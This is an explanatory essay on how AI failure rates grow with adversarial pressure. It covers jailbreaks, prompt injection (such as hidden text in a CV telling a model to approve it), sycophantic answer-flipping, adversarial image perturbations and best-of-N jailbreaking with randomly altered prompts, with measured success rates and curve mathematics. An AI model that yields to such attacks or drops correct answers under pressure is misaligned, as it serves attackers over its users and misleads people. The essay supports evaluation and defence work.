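# How AI model failure grows as adversarial pressure increases

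## What a failure curve measures

A failure curve shows how often an AI model fails at each level of adversarial pressure. Pressure can be anything measurable that an attacker can increase, such as the number of attempts, the number of example exchanges in the prompt, the number of turns in an argument or the size of a change to an image. A test at one level of pressure gives only one point on the curve, and two models that fail equally often at that level can differ widely at ten times the pressure.

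Most of the models are large language models. Developers first train such a model to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, and at that stage it will continue almost any text, including harmful text. They then train it to behave more like a helpful assistant, a stage called post-training. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers and the training favours the answers they prefer. Those judgments vary and contain errors, as Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* (2026) notes, so the method gives weak assurance. Post-training also teaches the model to refuse requests that its developer has ruled out.

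A model may refuse harmful requests most of the time but not always. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, respectively. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on 61 malicious coding requests, ten times each, without the extra filters it may add in its products. The model refused in 90.3% of runs, so a failure curve can start well above zero.

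### Four kinds of failure

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, to divert it from its user's task. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who has a model score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application. The model treats this text as an instruction because it processes instructions and data as one stream.

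People often conflate jailbreaks and injections, and some tricks work for both. *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak by its goal and target, which is the model's own safety training. It defines an injection by its mechanism, which is overriding someone else's instructions. An attacker who makes a support bot recommend a competitor has carried out an injection, even though safety training doesn't forbid anything the bot said.

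In sycophancy, the model gives up a correct or sound answer because the user pushes for another, and no forbidden content is involved. Earlier studies cited in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) found that just asking "Are you sure?" leads chat models to drop a correct answer on 10 to 80% of items, depending on the model and the wording. To measure this failure, a tester has to exclude two similar cases. First, a model that never knew the answer may also flip, so *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses the term "true sycophancy" only when the model answered correctly before the pressure began. Second, a model that changes its answer on good evidence has done the right thing, so *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires that answers stay the same when only the pressure changes and move when the evidence does.

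Classifier error is the oldest of the four failures in this research. A classifier sorts inputs into categories, and it errs when a small alteration to an input, such as a photograph, changes the label it assigns. How much an image can be altered before its label changes depends on its margin, which is its distance from the nearest boundary between labels.

These failures may not follow the same curve, since each depends on different learned behaviour. In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, while Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, was the company's most robust to date on an outside test of prompt injection. Even one failure in one model can have different curves in different settings. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that injection attacks on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, never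 succeeded in 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%.

### Counting successes, and who judges them

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests on which the attack produces the failure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is a share of requests, not responses. If the attacker may try N times, one success marks the request as broken. The notation ASR@N gives the number of attempts allowed, and leaving it out can mislead badly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a comparison that had credited one jailbreak method with 89% and its rival with 31%. The higher score was based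 on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the lower score on a single response.

By definition, ASR@N can never fall as N grows, because a later refusal does not undo an earlier successful attack, but the failure rate measured at each turn of a conversation can fall from one turn to the next.

A person, a list of refusal phrases or another model must judge whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into languages with little training data. The success rate was 96.0% when success meant that a response contained none of the listed refusal phrases, and 2.7% when a model graded the responses for specific and convincing content. For one of the target models, 31 of the 50 responses they reviewed only translated the request back into English. Researchers must also decide whether partial answers count as successes. *An Empirical Measurement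 of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compares six evaluators with human labels, counts them.

A judge's errors change the curve's shape as well as its height. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected one-attempt ASR as TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet one scores 46% and the other 60%. Repeated attempts make the error larger. If a model never fails and the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, independently each time, the measured ASR rises from 1% at one attempt per request to 63% at 100 attempts.

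*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) supports that worry. It checked four automated judges against more than 6,000 human labels and found that their accuracy on attacked outputs was close to chance, with false positives accumulating in attacks that sample many responses. The human labellers saw only responses that a first automated judge had already flagged, so the result covers disputed cases and leaves out the many plain refusals. However, disputed cases are the ones that increase with the number of attempts.

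### One request and the average of many

If each attempt on a request succeeds independently with a fixed chance p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, this chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts.

A test set mixes requests with different values of p, so its average may not be close to the value for any one request. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) states that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards around half the time when given 10 attempts. Two very different test sets would fit that figure. If every request had the same chance of success, about 6.7% per attempt, attackers would succeed on 97% of requests within 50 attempts. If they always succeeded on half the requests and never on the other half, 50 attempts would still give 50%. The Opus 4.6 figures rule out equal,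 independent chances. At 17.8% per attempt, about 98% of attacks would have succeeded by the 20th attempt, but more than a fifth had still failed after 200.

Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment on two Llama 2 chat models with 100 harmful prompts. They varied temperature and other settings that control how randomly the model picks its next word. The one-attempt ASR stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The 49-attempt ASR still rose with randomness, because more prompts had gone from practically zero chance of success to slightly above zero.

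Mixing can even change the mathematical form of the curve. A power law is a relation y = aN^(−b), which makes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. With an exponent b of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in N cuts y to a tenth. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied repeated jailbreak attempts on 159 harmful prompts. On each prompt, the chance that every attempt had failed shrank exponentially, by a constant factor per attempt. The average across prompts mostly followed a much slower power law. (Their y is the negative logarithm of the average ASR, which nearly equals the attack failure rate, one minus the ASR, once most prompts have given way.)

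The cause is a small group of requests with very small values of p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average attack failure rate after N attempts is 1/(N + 1), which is 10% after 9 attempts and 1% after 99. For a single request with p at 50%, the rate would be 0.2% after 9 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears exactly when the density of requests near p = 0 also follows a power law, with exponent b − 1. One model they studied, Llama 3 8B, had no such resistant group and showed no power law.

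### The shapes a curve can take

The numbers in the tables below are invented. Each step of pressure could be an attempt, a turn or a doubling of the number of examples. In a steady rise, each step adds about the same amount of failure.

| Pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (%) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |

A threshold is a narrow range of pressure over which failure goes from rare to common.

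| Pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (%) | 0.7 | 4.7 | 27 | 73 | 95 | 99.3 |

Whether this looks like a break depends on the scale. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), stretch out the region near 0 and 100%. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 90% has 2.2. In the threshold table the log-odds rise by 2 at every step, which makes a straight line, so someone plotting on that scale could have predicted the jump from the first few points. Averaging can also hide thresholds. If every request has a sharp threshold but the thresholds lie at different pressures, the average failure rate may rise as gradually as it does in the first table.

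Saturation means levelling off, so that further pressure adds little.

| Pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative failure (%) | 20 | 32 | 38 | 41 | 42 | 42 |

For conversations, a more detailed measure is the hazard, which is the chance that the model fails at a given turn if it has not failed already. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applied it to nine models that had answered a question correctly and then faced up to eight challenges. With a constant hazard of 10%, 43% of such conversations would have no failure after eight turns. In the saturation table, the hazard drops from 20% at the first step to 15%, then 9%, and finally zero. The hazard may drop because the model becomes more resistant as the conversation goes on, or because the conversations most likely to fail did so early and only the others remain.

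Hazards also differ between models on the same task. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models in a scenario where they were supposed to wait, minute by minute, before eating. GPT-4o-mini had a low and nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hazard was concentrated in the first two or three minutes, while Llama 3.1 8B's peaked early and rose again near the end.

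Some curves rise and then fall.

| Pressure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure (%) | 5 | 20 | 45 | 40 | 25 | 10 |

More pressure can coincide with less failure. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) measured sycophancy in the written reasoning of five models that handle both images and text. In two of them, the rate was lower under several turns of pressure than under one, falling from 61.4% to 56.7% for Mistral Small 4. Comparing only two conditions can't show where the rate would peak.

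Hysteresis is a difference in behaviour, at the same present pressure, that depends on past pressure.

| Pressure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure while pressure rises (%) | 2 | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Failure while pressure falls (%) | 25 | 40 | 50 | 60 |

To see the lower row, a tester has to run a recovery test, which eases the pressure but keeps the conversation history. Starting a new conversation for every measurement erases that history, so the lower row doesn't show up.

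### What a defender can cap or observe

Attackers choose how many attempts to make, how many examples to supply and how many turns to argue. A company that serves a model through accounts can cap all three per account by limiting requests, prompt length and conversation length. It cannot limit the computing an attacker does elsewhere. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the prompt against a different model, and the company sees only the finished text.

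A cap on attempts also has to apply to the attacker. In a jailbreak the attacker is typically the user, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes, whereas an indirect injection arrives in a web page, email or document that the model fetches, so the account belongs to the victim. Anthropic gives the example of one malicious email sent to a thousand inboxes, which amounts to a thousand attempts by the attacker but only one on each account.

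Defenders can observe some kinds of pressure that they cannot cap. David C advises logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an injection before it works. Li and colleagues built a monitor that flagged most failing conversations several turns before the first wrong answer, with a modest number of false alarms. A failure curve can help a defender set a limit if it is plotted against something the defender can cap, or an alarm if it is plotted against something the defender can observe. A curve plotted against an attacker's private computing doesn't directly help with either, though it may still show how large the risk is.

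### The model's share and the test's share

Every kind of pressure raises two questions: what shape the failure curve takes, and how much of that shape is due to the model rather than the test. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) shows how a test's design can create an apparent threshold. Four models answered questions altered at five levels of severity. Accuracy held up fairly well through level four, then collapsed at level five, where o4-mini, the strongest model, scored 65%, down from 98% on unaltered questions. But the testers had also put the questions with impossible premises at level five, and every model failed almost all of them. The collapse therefore reflects a change in the kind of question at least as much as a limit to the pressure the models could withstand.

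The wording of adversarial pressure can matter as much as the amount. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) compared twelve pressure scripts, six each from two people working independently, with a standard script on three small models. With the new scripts, the share of correct answers that collapsed was 13, 22 and 29 percentage points lower on average, depending on the model. On Qwen 3.5 4B, individual scripts ranged from 22 points below the standard script to 8 above it. Each comparison used fewer than 40 questions, so the exact sizes are uncertain, but both writers' scripts lowered the share on average for every model. If the wording of the challenge changes between turns, a ten-point rise in failures could come from the new wording alone.

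## Size of the change to the input

When someone alters an image to fool a classifier, a short proof establishes part of the failure curve's shape without any testing. Most of the later work on language models has no such proof.

Pressure here means the size of the change to the input. A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, each from 0 to 255. The most common measure of size, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any one of those numbers, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every number in the image by up to 8 steps. Another measure, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 change of 1.0 could shift one pixel by 255 steps, ten pixels by 80 each or 1,000 pixels by 8 each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*).

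### Why the true curve never falls

The perturbation radius, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The worst-case error, E(ε), is the share of test images for which at least one change of size ε or less makes the classifier wrong. E(0) is the error rate on unaltered images. Many papers instead report robust accuracy, which is 1 − E(ε).

Suppose a change of size 3 makes the classifier mislabel an image. A radius of 5 also permits that change, so the image still counts as an error at radius 5. E(ε) therefore never decreases as the radius grows. This holds for any fixed classifier and any way of measuring size, provided that an attacker allowed more pressure can still use less. A prompt with exactly 100 examples doesn't allow fewer, so the failure rate can fall as the number of examples grows.

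An image's margin is the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier wrong, so the failure curve for a single image is one sharp step at its margin. For five images with margins of 1/255, 2/255, 2/255, 5/255 and 9/255, the share that can be made to fail rises to 20% at 1/255, 60% at 2/255, 80% at 5/255 and 100% at 9/255.

| Radius (in 255ths) | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images with an error in reach | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
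| E(ε) | 20% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

E(ε) is the share of images whose margin is at most ε, so it is the cumulative distribution of the margins. With ten thousand images, the steps are too small to see and the curve usually looks smooth. The curve is steep where many images have similar margins. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed studying the whole curve instead of the error at one chosen radius.

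### Why a measured curve can dip

For a large network, nobody can check every permitted change. Testers instead run an attack, which is a search for a change that causes an error. Any error the search finds is real, but it can miss others, so the measured curve is a lower bound on E(ε).

Measured error dips when the search finds fewer errors at a larger radius than at a smaller one. In the example above, suppose an attack finds all three errors at radius 2. At radius 5 the tester starts a new search, which fails on two of the four vulnerable images. The measured error falls from 60% to 40% while the true error rises from 60% to 80%. The 40% can't be right, because the tester could have reused the changes found at radius 2.

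Most strong attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the image most increases the classifier's error score. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, showed that some defences disrupt the gradient without fixing the classifier's errors. A defence may include a step with no usable gradient, add randomness, or chain together so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of nine defences accepted at one 2018 conference relied on such effects. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, without exceeding the size of change that each defence claimed to withstand. Four of the seven, tested on their own, had 0% accuracy under attack.

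*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned this experience into a checklist for testers. Several of its checks compare two attacks, or two settings of one attack, where one should logically do better than the other.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Success falls as the radius grows | The larger radius permits every smaller change |
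| Success stays below 100% with no limit on size | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | More steps should only improve the search |
| An attack without access to the model's internals beats one with access | The second attacker can do everything the first can |
| Random changes find errors that the gradient search missed | The gradient is probably misleading |
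| Doubling the number of steps still raises success | The search had not finished |

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to verify that success "strictly" increases with the radius, but the proof shows only that it can't decrease. A true curve can be flat over a range of radii that contains no image's margin, as between 2 and 5 in the example, or once it has reached 100%. They also warn that a useless defence could pass every check on the list.

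Some claims about a classifier's accuracy under attack cannot be true, whichever attack was used to test it. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, about half the full range of pixel values, an attacker can turn any picture into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a radius of 0.7.

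Dips have since revealed a weakness in at least one published defence. *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) applied the checklist to the AI-Guardian defence and noted that every plot in one figure of the defence's paper had several points where the attacker succeeded less often with a larger radius. A better attack with a radius of 0.25 then reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% and produced the wrong label the attacker wanted in 92% of cases.

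A curve without dips may still come from a weak attack. Some attacks search for the smallest harmful change to each image, and the tester then sorts the images by the distances found. This always gives a rising curve, even if every distance is far too large. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) address this by running a large pool of attacks and keeping the smallest distance found for each image. They can then measure how far each attack falls short of the pool's combined result. That result is still only an upper bound on the smallest harmful change, because an attack outside the pool might find a smaller one.

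AutoAttack, the field's standard test, runs a fixed sequence of four attacks. In the comparison, combinations of attacks chosen from the pool matched or beat it on 12 of 13 models under ℓ2 and on up to 10 of 13 under ℓ∞, so even well-established robustness figures may be somewhat too favourable.

### Inside and outside the training radius

Classifiers with ordinary training fail under very small changes to the input. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) tested small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten categories. The network with ordinary training had an error of 60% at a perturbation radius of 1/255 and 99% at 4/255.

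Adversarial training raises the margins. The developer repeatedly attacks the training images within a chosen radius and adjusts the network to label the altered images correctly. Mądry and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255. The resulting network had an error of 12.7% on clean images and 54.2% under a 20-step attack at that radius. A 7-step attack at the same radius gave an error of 50.0% and a one-step attack 43.9%, so testing with only the one-step attack would have understated the error by about ten points.

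*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) reports how two such networks perform when perturbations exceed the radius used in training. One network classified CIFAR-10 images, and the other classified handwritten digits from MNIST.

| Network | Training radius | Error on clean images | Error at the training radius | Error beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 13% | 47% | 82% at 16/255, 99% at 32/255 |
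| MNIST | 0.3 | 2% | 9% | 85% at 0.4 |

The CIFAR-10 network gets worse gradually. On the log-odds scale, its four error rates are about −1.9, −0.1, 1.5 and 4.6, which is close to a straight line when plotted against the radius. A line through the first two predicts an error rate of 84% at 16/255, and the measured rate was 82%. The same method fails on MNIST, where the line through the error rates at 0 and 0.3 predicts 14% at 0.4, but the measured rate was 85%. About three quarters of the digits had measured margins between 0.3 and 0.4, and tests that stopped at 0.3 did not reveal this.

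This cliff seems to come from the training, not the digits. Risse and colleagues found that the closest pair of MNIST images of different digits are 0.88 apart, so the digits do not start to blend into one another at 0.3. Changing the training method moved the cliff. In *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019), a network trained with a new method had nearly the same accuracy as the one from Mądry and colleagues up to 0.3. At 0.4, the new network still classified 76.3% of digits correctly, compared with 2.6% for the older one.

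(That 2.6% corresponds to an error of 97.4%, against 85% in the table for a network trained in the same way. The networks may differ slightly, or one attack may have missed errors that the other found.)

Risse and colleagues saw a similar bend near the training radius in two networks trained by a different method, one on digits and one on pictures of clothing. They suspect overfitting, since training may push the margins just past the radius it uses to score the network and no further. If so, testing only at that radius would give the most favorable picture of the network's robustness.

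### When the better model depends on the radius

Two models' failure rates can both rise as the change to the input grows and still cross, so the model that fails less at one size can fail more at another. Risse and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 at three radii (limits on the size of the change), all within the range that papers commonly use. Robust-loss training and margin training are alternatives to adversarial training. Margin training is designed to keep images away from the boundaries between labels under two measures of size at once.

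| Error at radius | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust-loss training | 43% | 57% | 73% |
| Margin training | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training is the best of the four methods at a radius of 1/255, but at 8/255 it falls well behind robust-loss training and is about level with margin training. The ranking is different at each of the three radii, but a paper that reported only one of them would look conclusive. Risse and colleagues examined 22 robustness papers from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for a single radius.

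The ranking of two classifiers can reverse as the radius grows because their margins can be distributed differently. Suppose one classifier gives every image a margin of 3, while another gives half the images a margin of 1 and the other half a margin of 10. Between radius 2 and radius 5, the first classifier's error rate rises from 0% to 100%, while the second's stays at 50%. Risse and colleagues prove that the ranking can reverse any number of times. For any two finite lists of radii with no radius in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every radius on the first list and the other is better at every radius on the second. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) also found that which of two models was better could change with the radius and with the number of steps the attack took.

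The most common crossing is between the curves of robust and non-robust models, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. The architecture that Mądry and colleagues used had an error rate of 4.8% on clean images after ordinary training and 12.7% after adversarial training.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss of clean accuracy for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, which scores models with AutoAttack. The table gives the most robust model in each category. Its last column is the clean error of the best model trained without regard to attacks. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with a hundred classes, and ImageNet has a thousand classes of larger photographs.

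| Test | Error at the test radius | Clean error | Clean error of the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 24.7% | 6.4% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 12.7% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 55.2% | 24.9% | 3.9% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.9% | 21.2% | 9.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the error at 8/255 has fallen from 54.2% in 2017 to 24.7%, even though AutoAttack is a harder test than the one Mądry and colleagues used. But the best model still misclassifies about a quarter of the images after a change that people can barely see. Progress on the leaderboard also appears to have stopped, since its newest model in July 2026 dated from 2024. Part of the gap in clean error between robust and ordinary models comes from differences in architecture, not from the training. When Bunzel compared models with the same or a closely related architecture, the average gap on CIFAR-10 under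 ℓ∞ was 7.6 percentage points, against 12.0 when the comparison was with the best ordinary model.

Each RobustBench category uses only one radius, and Scionis and colleagues found that the rankings depend heavily on it. When they varied the radius, 17 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. They propose ranking models by how far each model's whole curve falls short of the best result at each radius. This avoids choosing one radius arbitrarily, but any single score hides where the curves cross, so someone who expects only small changes still needs to see the left end of the curve.

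### Certified radii

A certified radius is a distance around a particular image within which a proof guarantees that the classifier's label will not change. Attacks can show that a classifier fails, but they cannot prove that it is safe.

Cohen and colleagues obtain one with a method called randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs an existing classifier on all of them and returns the most frequent label. If an attacker shifts the original image slightly, the noisy copies shift with it. When the shift is small compared with the noise, the possible noisy copies before and after the shift overlap so much that the vote can change only by a limited amount, so a label that won by a wide margin must still win.

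Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label, and p_B the probability for the runner-up. The label is then safe against any change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 90% and p_B = 10%, the two terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is 0.64. If the winning label takes 99% of the vote and the runner-up 1%, R rises to 1.16. Cohen and colleagues prove that these probabilities alone can't support a larger guarantee.

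On a sample of 500 ImageNet pictures, they measured the share for which the smoothed classifier was both correct and provably safe.

| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Correct on clean images | 67% | 57% | 57% | 44% |

The table shows the best noise level for each radius, so it combines results from several classifiers. More noise makes larger certificates possible but also makes the pictures harder to recognise, which is why the values in the second row fall.

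A certificate gives an upper bound on the failure curve. If 49% of images are certified at radius 0.5, the worst-case error there is at most 51%. An attack on the same classifier gives a lower bound. For any one noise level σ, certified accuracy falls gradually and then drops suddenly to zero. This drop is misleading because it comes from the sampling. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image get the same label, the certified radius can be at most about 4σ at 99.9% confidence. With σ = 0.25, no certificate can extend past about 1.0, however robust the classifier is.

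The guarantee is statistical, and each certificate in these experiments has up to a 0.1% chance of error. It covers only ℓ2 changes to the images tested, and Carlini and colleagues note that such a proof gives no assurance about other images. The radius is also hard to use as a limit in practice, because a defender usually receives only the altered image and so cannot measure the change or stop an attacker from making a larger one.

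### Why text has no natural radius

A small radius is meaningful for images because changes within it don't alter the correct answer. Risse and colleagues found that the closest two CIFAR-10 images from different categories are 0.27 apart, or about 69/255, so a change of 8/255 is very unlikely to turn a cat into a dog. The safe radius varies even among image sets. A radius of 0.3 is reasonable for handwritten digits but would make no sense for German traffic signs, where the closest such pair is only 0.07 apart.

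Text has no equivalent scale because, as Carlini and colleagues observe, language is discrete, unlike images and sound. A word can't be moved by 1/255. A tester can count edited characters or words instead, and the monotonicity proof still works, since a limit of ten edits also allows every change possible with five. But the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding "not" to a sentence is one edit and can reverse the correct answer, while a paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the answer unchanged.

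Attackers of language models often have no reason to keep the change small. Carlini and colleagues make the same point about malware, which has to keep doing its damage after it is altered but need not resemble the original program. In a jailbreak, the user writes the whole prompt and can move as far from a plain request as they like, as long as the answer is still useful to them. Tests of language models therefore mostly measure pressure in other units, the simplest of which is the number of attempts the attacker gets.

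## Number of attempts

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a request it refuses once may succeed on a later try. An attacker who can try many times needs little skill and no access to the model's internals.

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repeated attempts alone. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set, and sent each one with small random changes to the text, such as altered capitalization, that left it readable. If the model refused, they made new random changes and tried again, up to 10,000 times. For models that accept images or speech, they put the request into an image or a recording, varied how it looked or sounded, and allowed 7,200 attempts. Each attempt ignored the results of earlier ones, unlike in attacks that learn from each refusal, where the attacker's skill matters as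 well as the number of attempts.

| Model | Text, 10,000 attempts | Images, 7,200 attempts | Speech, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 56% | 71% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78% | 33% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 25% | 59% |

These 2024 models rarely failed when asked once. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of the unaltered requests (1 of 159), and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave none. With 100 attempts per request, the ASR was 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o run cost $9. For the Claude and GPT models, the first 100 attempts produced 53 to 71% of the successes found within 10,000 text attempts. For the Gemini models, they produced only 22 to 30%, so a test that stopped at 100 attempts would have missed most of their failures.

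Circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content, lowered the failure rate, but the rate still rose with more attempts. After 10,000 attempts, a small Llama model with this defence failed on 52% of requests, compared with 94% for a similar model without it.

Repetition adds pressure only if the attempts can turn out differently. When the randomness in the model's word choice was switched off, sending the same text 500 times achieved little more than sending it once. With the randomness on, repeating the same text did help, but 500 randomly altered versions succeeded on 3.5 to 22 times as many requests, depending on the model. When Hughes and colleagues resent a prompt that had succeeded, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time.

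GPT-4o graded the responses, and people then reviewed every one it flagged as harmful. A response counted as a success if it contained any relevant information, even if incomplete. The review removed false positives but also affected the shape of some curves. The search on a request stopped as soon as GPT-4o flagged a success. If a reviewer later overturned that verdict, the request counted as unbroken even though most of its attempts had never run. Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateaus they saw for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this, so those plateaus are not evidence of saturation.

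### A slow power law

For many models, the results fit a power law, −log(ASR) = aN^(−b), where ASR is the attack success rate and N is the number of attempts. As N grows, the left-hand side falls toward 0, which means the success rate approaches 100%. The exponent b was similar for many models, but a, which sets the height of the curve, varied a good deal.

For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log(ASR) fell slowly, from 0.89 at 100 attempts to 0.25 at 10,000 (using natural logarithms). A power law through those two points has an exponent of about 0.28 and gives an ASR of 75% at 6,000 attempts, close to the 74% that Hughes and colleagues report. At that exponent, halving −log(ASR) takes about twelve times as many attempts. Adding other kinds of pressure can greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. When Hughes and colleagues also filled the prompt with example exchanges, they reached 74% after 274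 attempts instead of 6,000.

If every attempt on a request had the same chance p of success, ASR@N would equal 1 − (1 − p)^N, and the attack failure rate on that request would shrink exponentially, much faster than any power law. If p were also the same for every request in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet test, an ASR of 41% at 100 attempts would put p at about 0.5%, and the attacker would have broken 99.5% of the requests by the 1,000th attempt. In the actual test, 22% were still unbroken after 10,000 attempts.

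### How different requests produce it

The formula can hold for each request but not for the average across requests. For example, one request might have p = 0.1 and another p = 0.001. The last row shows the result if both had the average chance, 0.0505.

| Attempts per request | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the easy request | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Success on the hard request | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
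| Average of the two | 5% | 33% | 55% | 82% |
| If both had the average chance | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |

The easy request accounts for nearly all of the early rise and the hard one for nearly all of the later rise. In between, the average seems to level off, rising by less than three percentage points from 50 to 100 attempts. A tester who stopped at 100 could conclude that the attack had reached its limit at about half of the requests, but the average would rise past that level with ten times as many attempts.

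When an attack is repeated on many requests, it tends to succeed on the easy ones first, so those that remain are increasingly hard. Let p be the chance that a single attempt on a given request succeeds. After N attempts on each request, the attack has succeeded on most requests with p well above 1/N but not on most with p well below it, so the attack failure rate is roughly the share of requests with p below 1/N. If that share falls by a factor of 2.5 each time the cut-off for p falls by a factor of ten, then each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the failure rate by a factor of 2.5, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.4.

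Schaeffer and colleagues found such a tail of very small values of p in the prompts that Hughes and colleagues had tested. On most models, even the easiest requests had a low chance of success per attempt, often no higher than 1% or 10%. The same explanation held for a harmless task, in which a family of small language models repeatedly attempted 128 mathematics problems. The power law therefore seems to reflect how difficulty varies within a set of tasks more than how safety training breaks down.

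The power law lasts only if the distribution of p across requests extends towards zero. If no request has a p below some minimum, the attack's average failure rate eventually falls exponentially, as it does for a single request. On Llama 3 8B, the exception to the power law, the attack succeeded for every request within the permitted attempts.

### The Beta case

The exact curve is easy to derive if the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density at p is

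p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β),

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small α puts many requests near p = 0, and a large β leaves few near p = 1.

The average attack failure rate after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The integral is therefore another constant of the same kind, and

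1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).

These constants can be written with the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, since B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β). The Γ(α) terms cancel, which leaves

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)].

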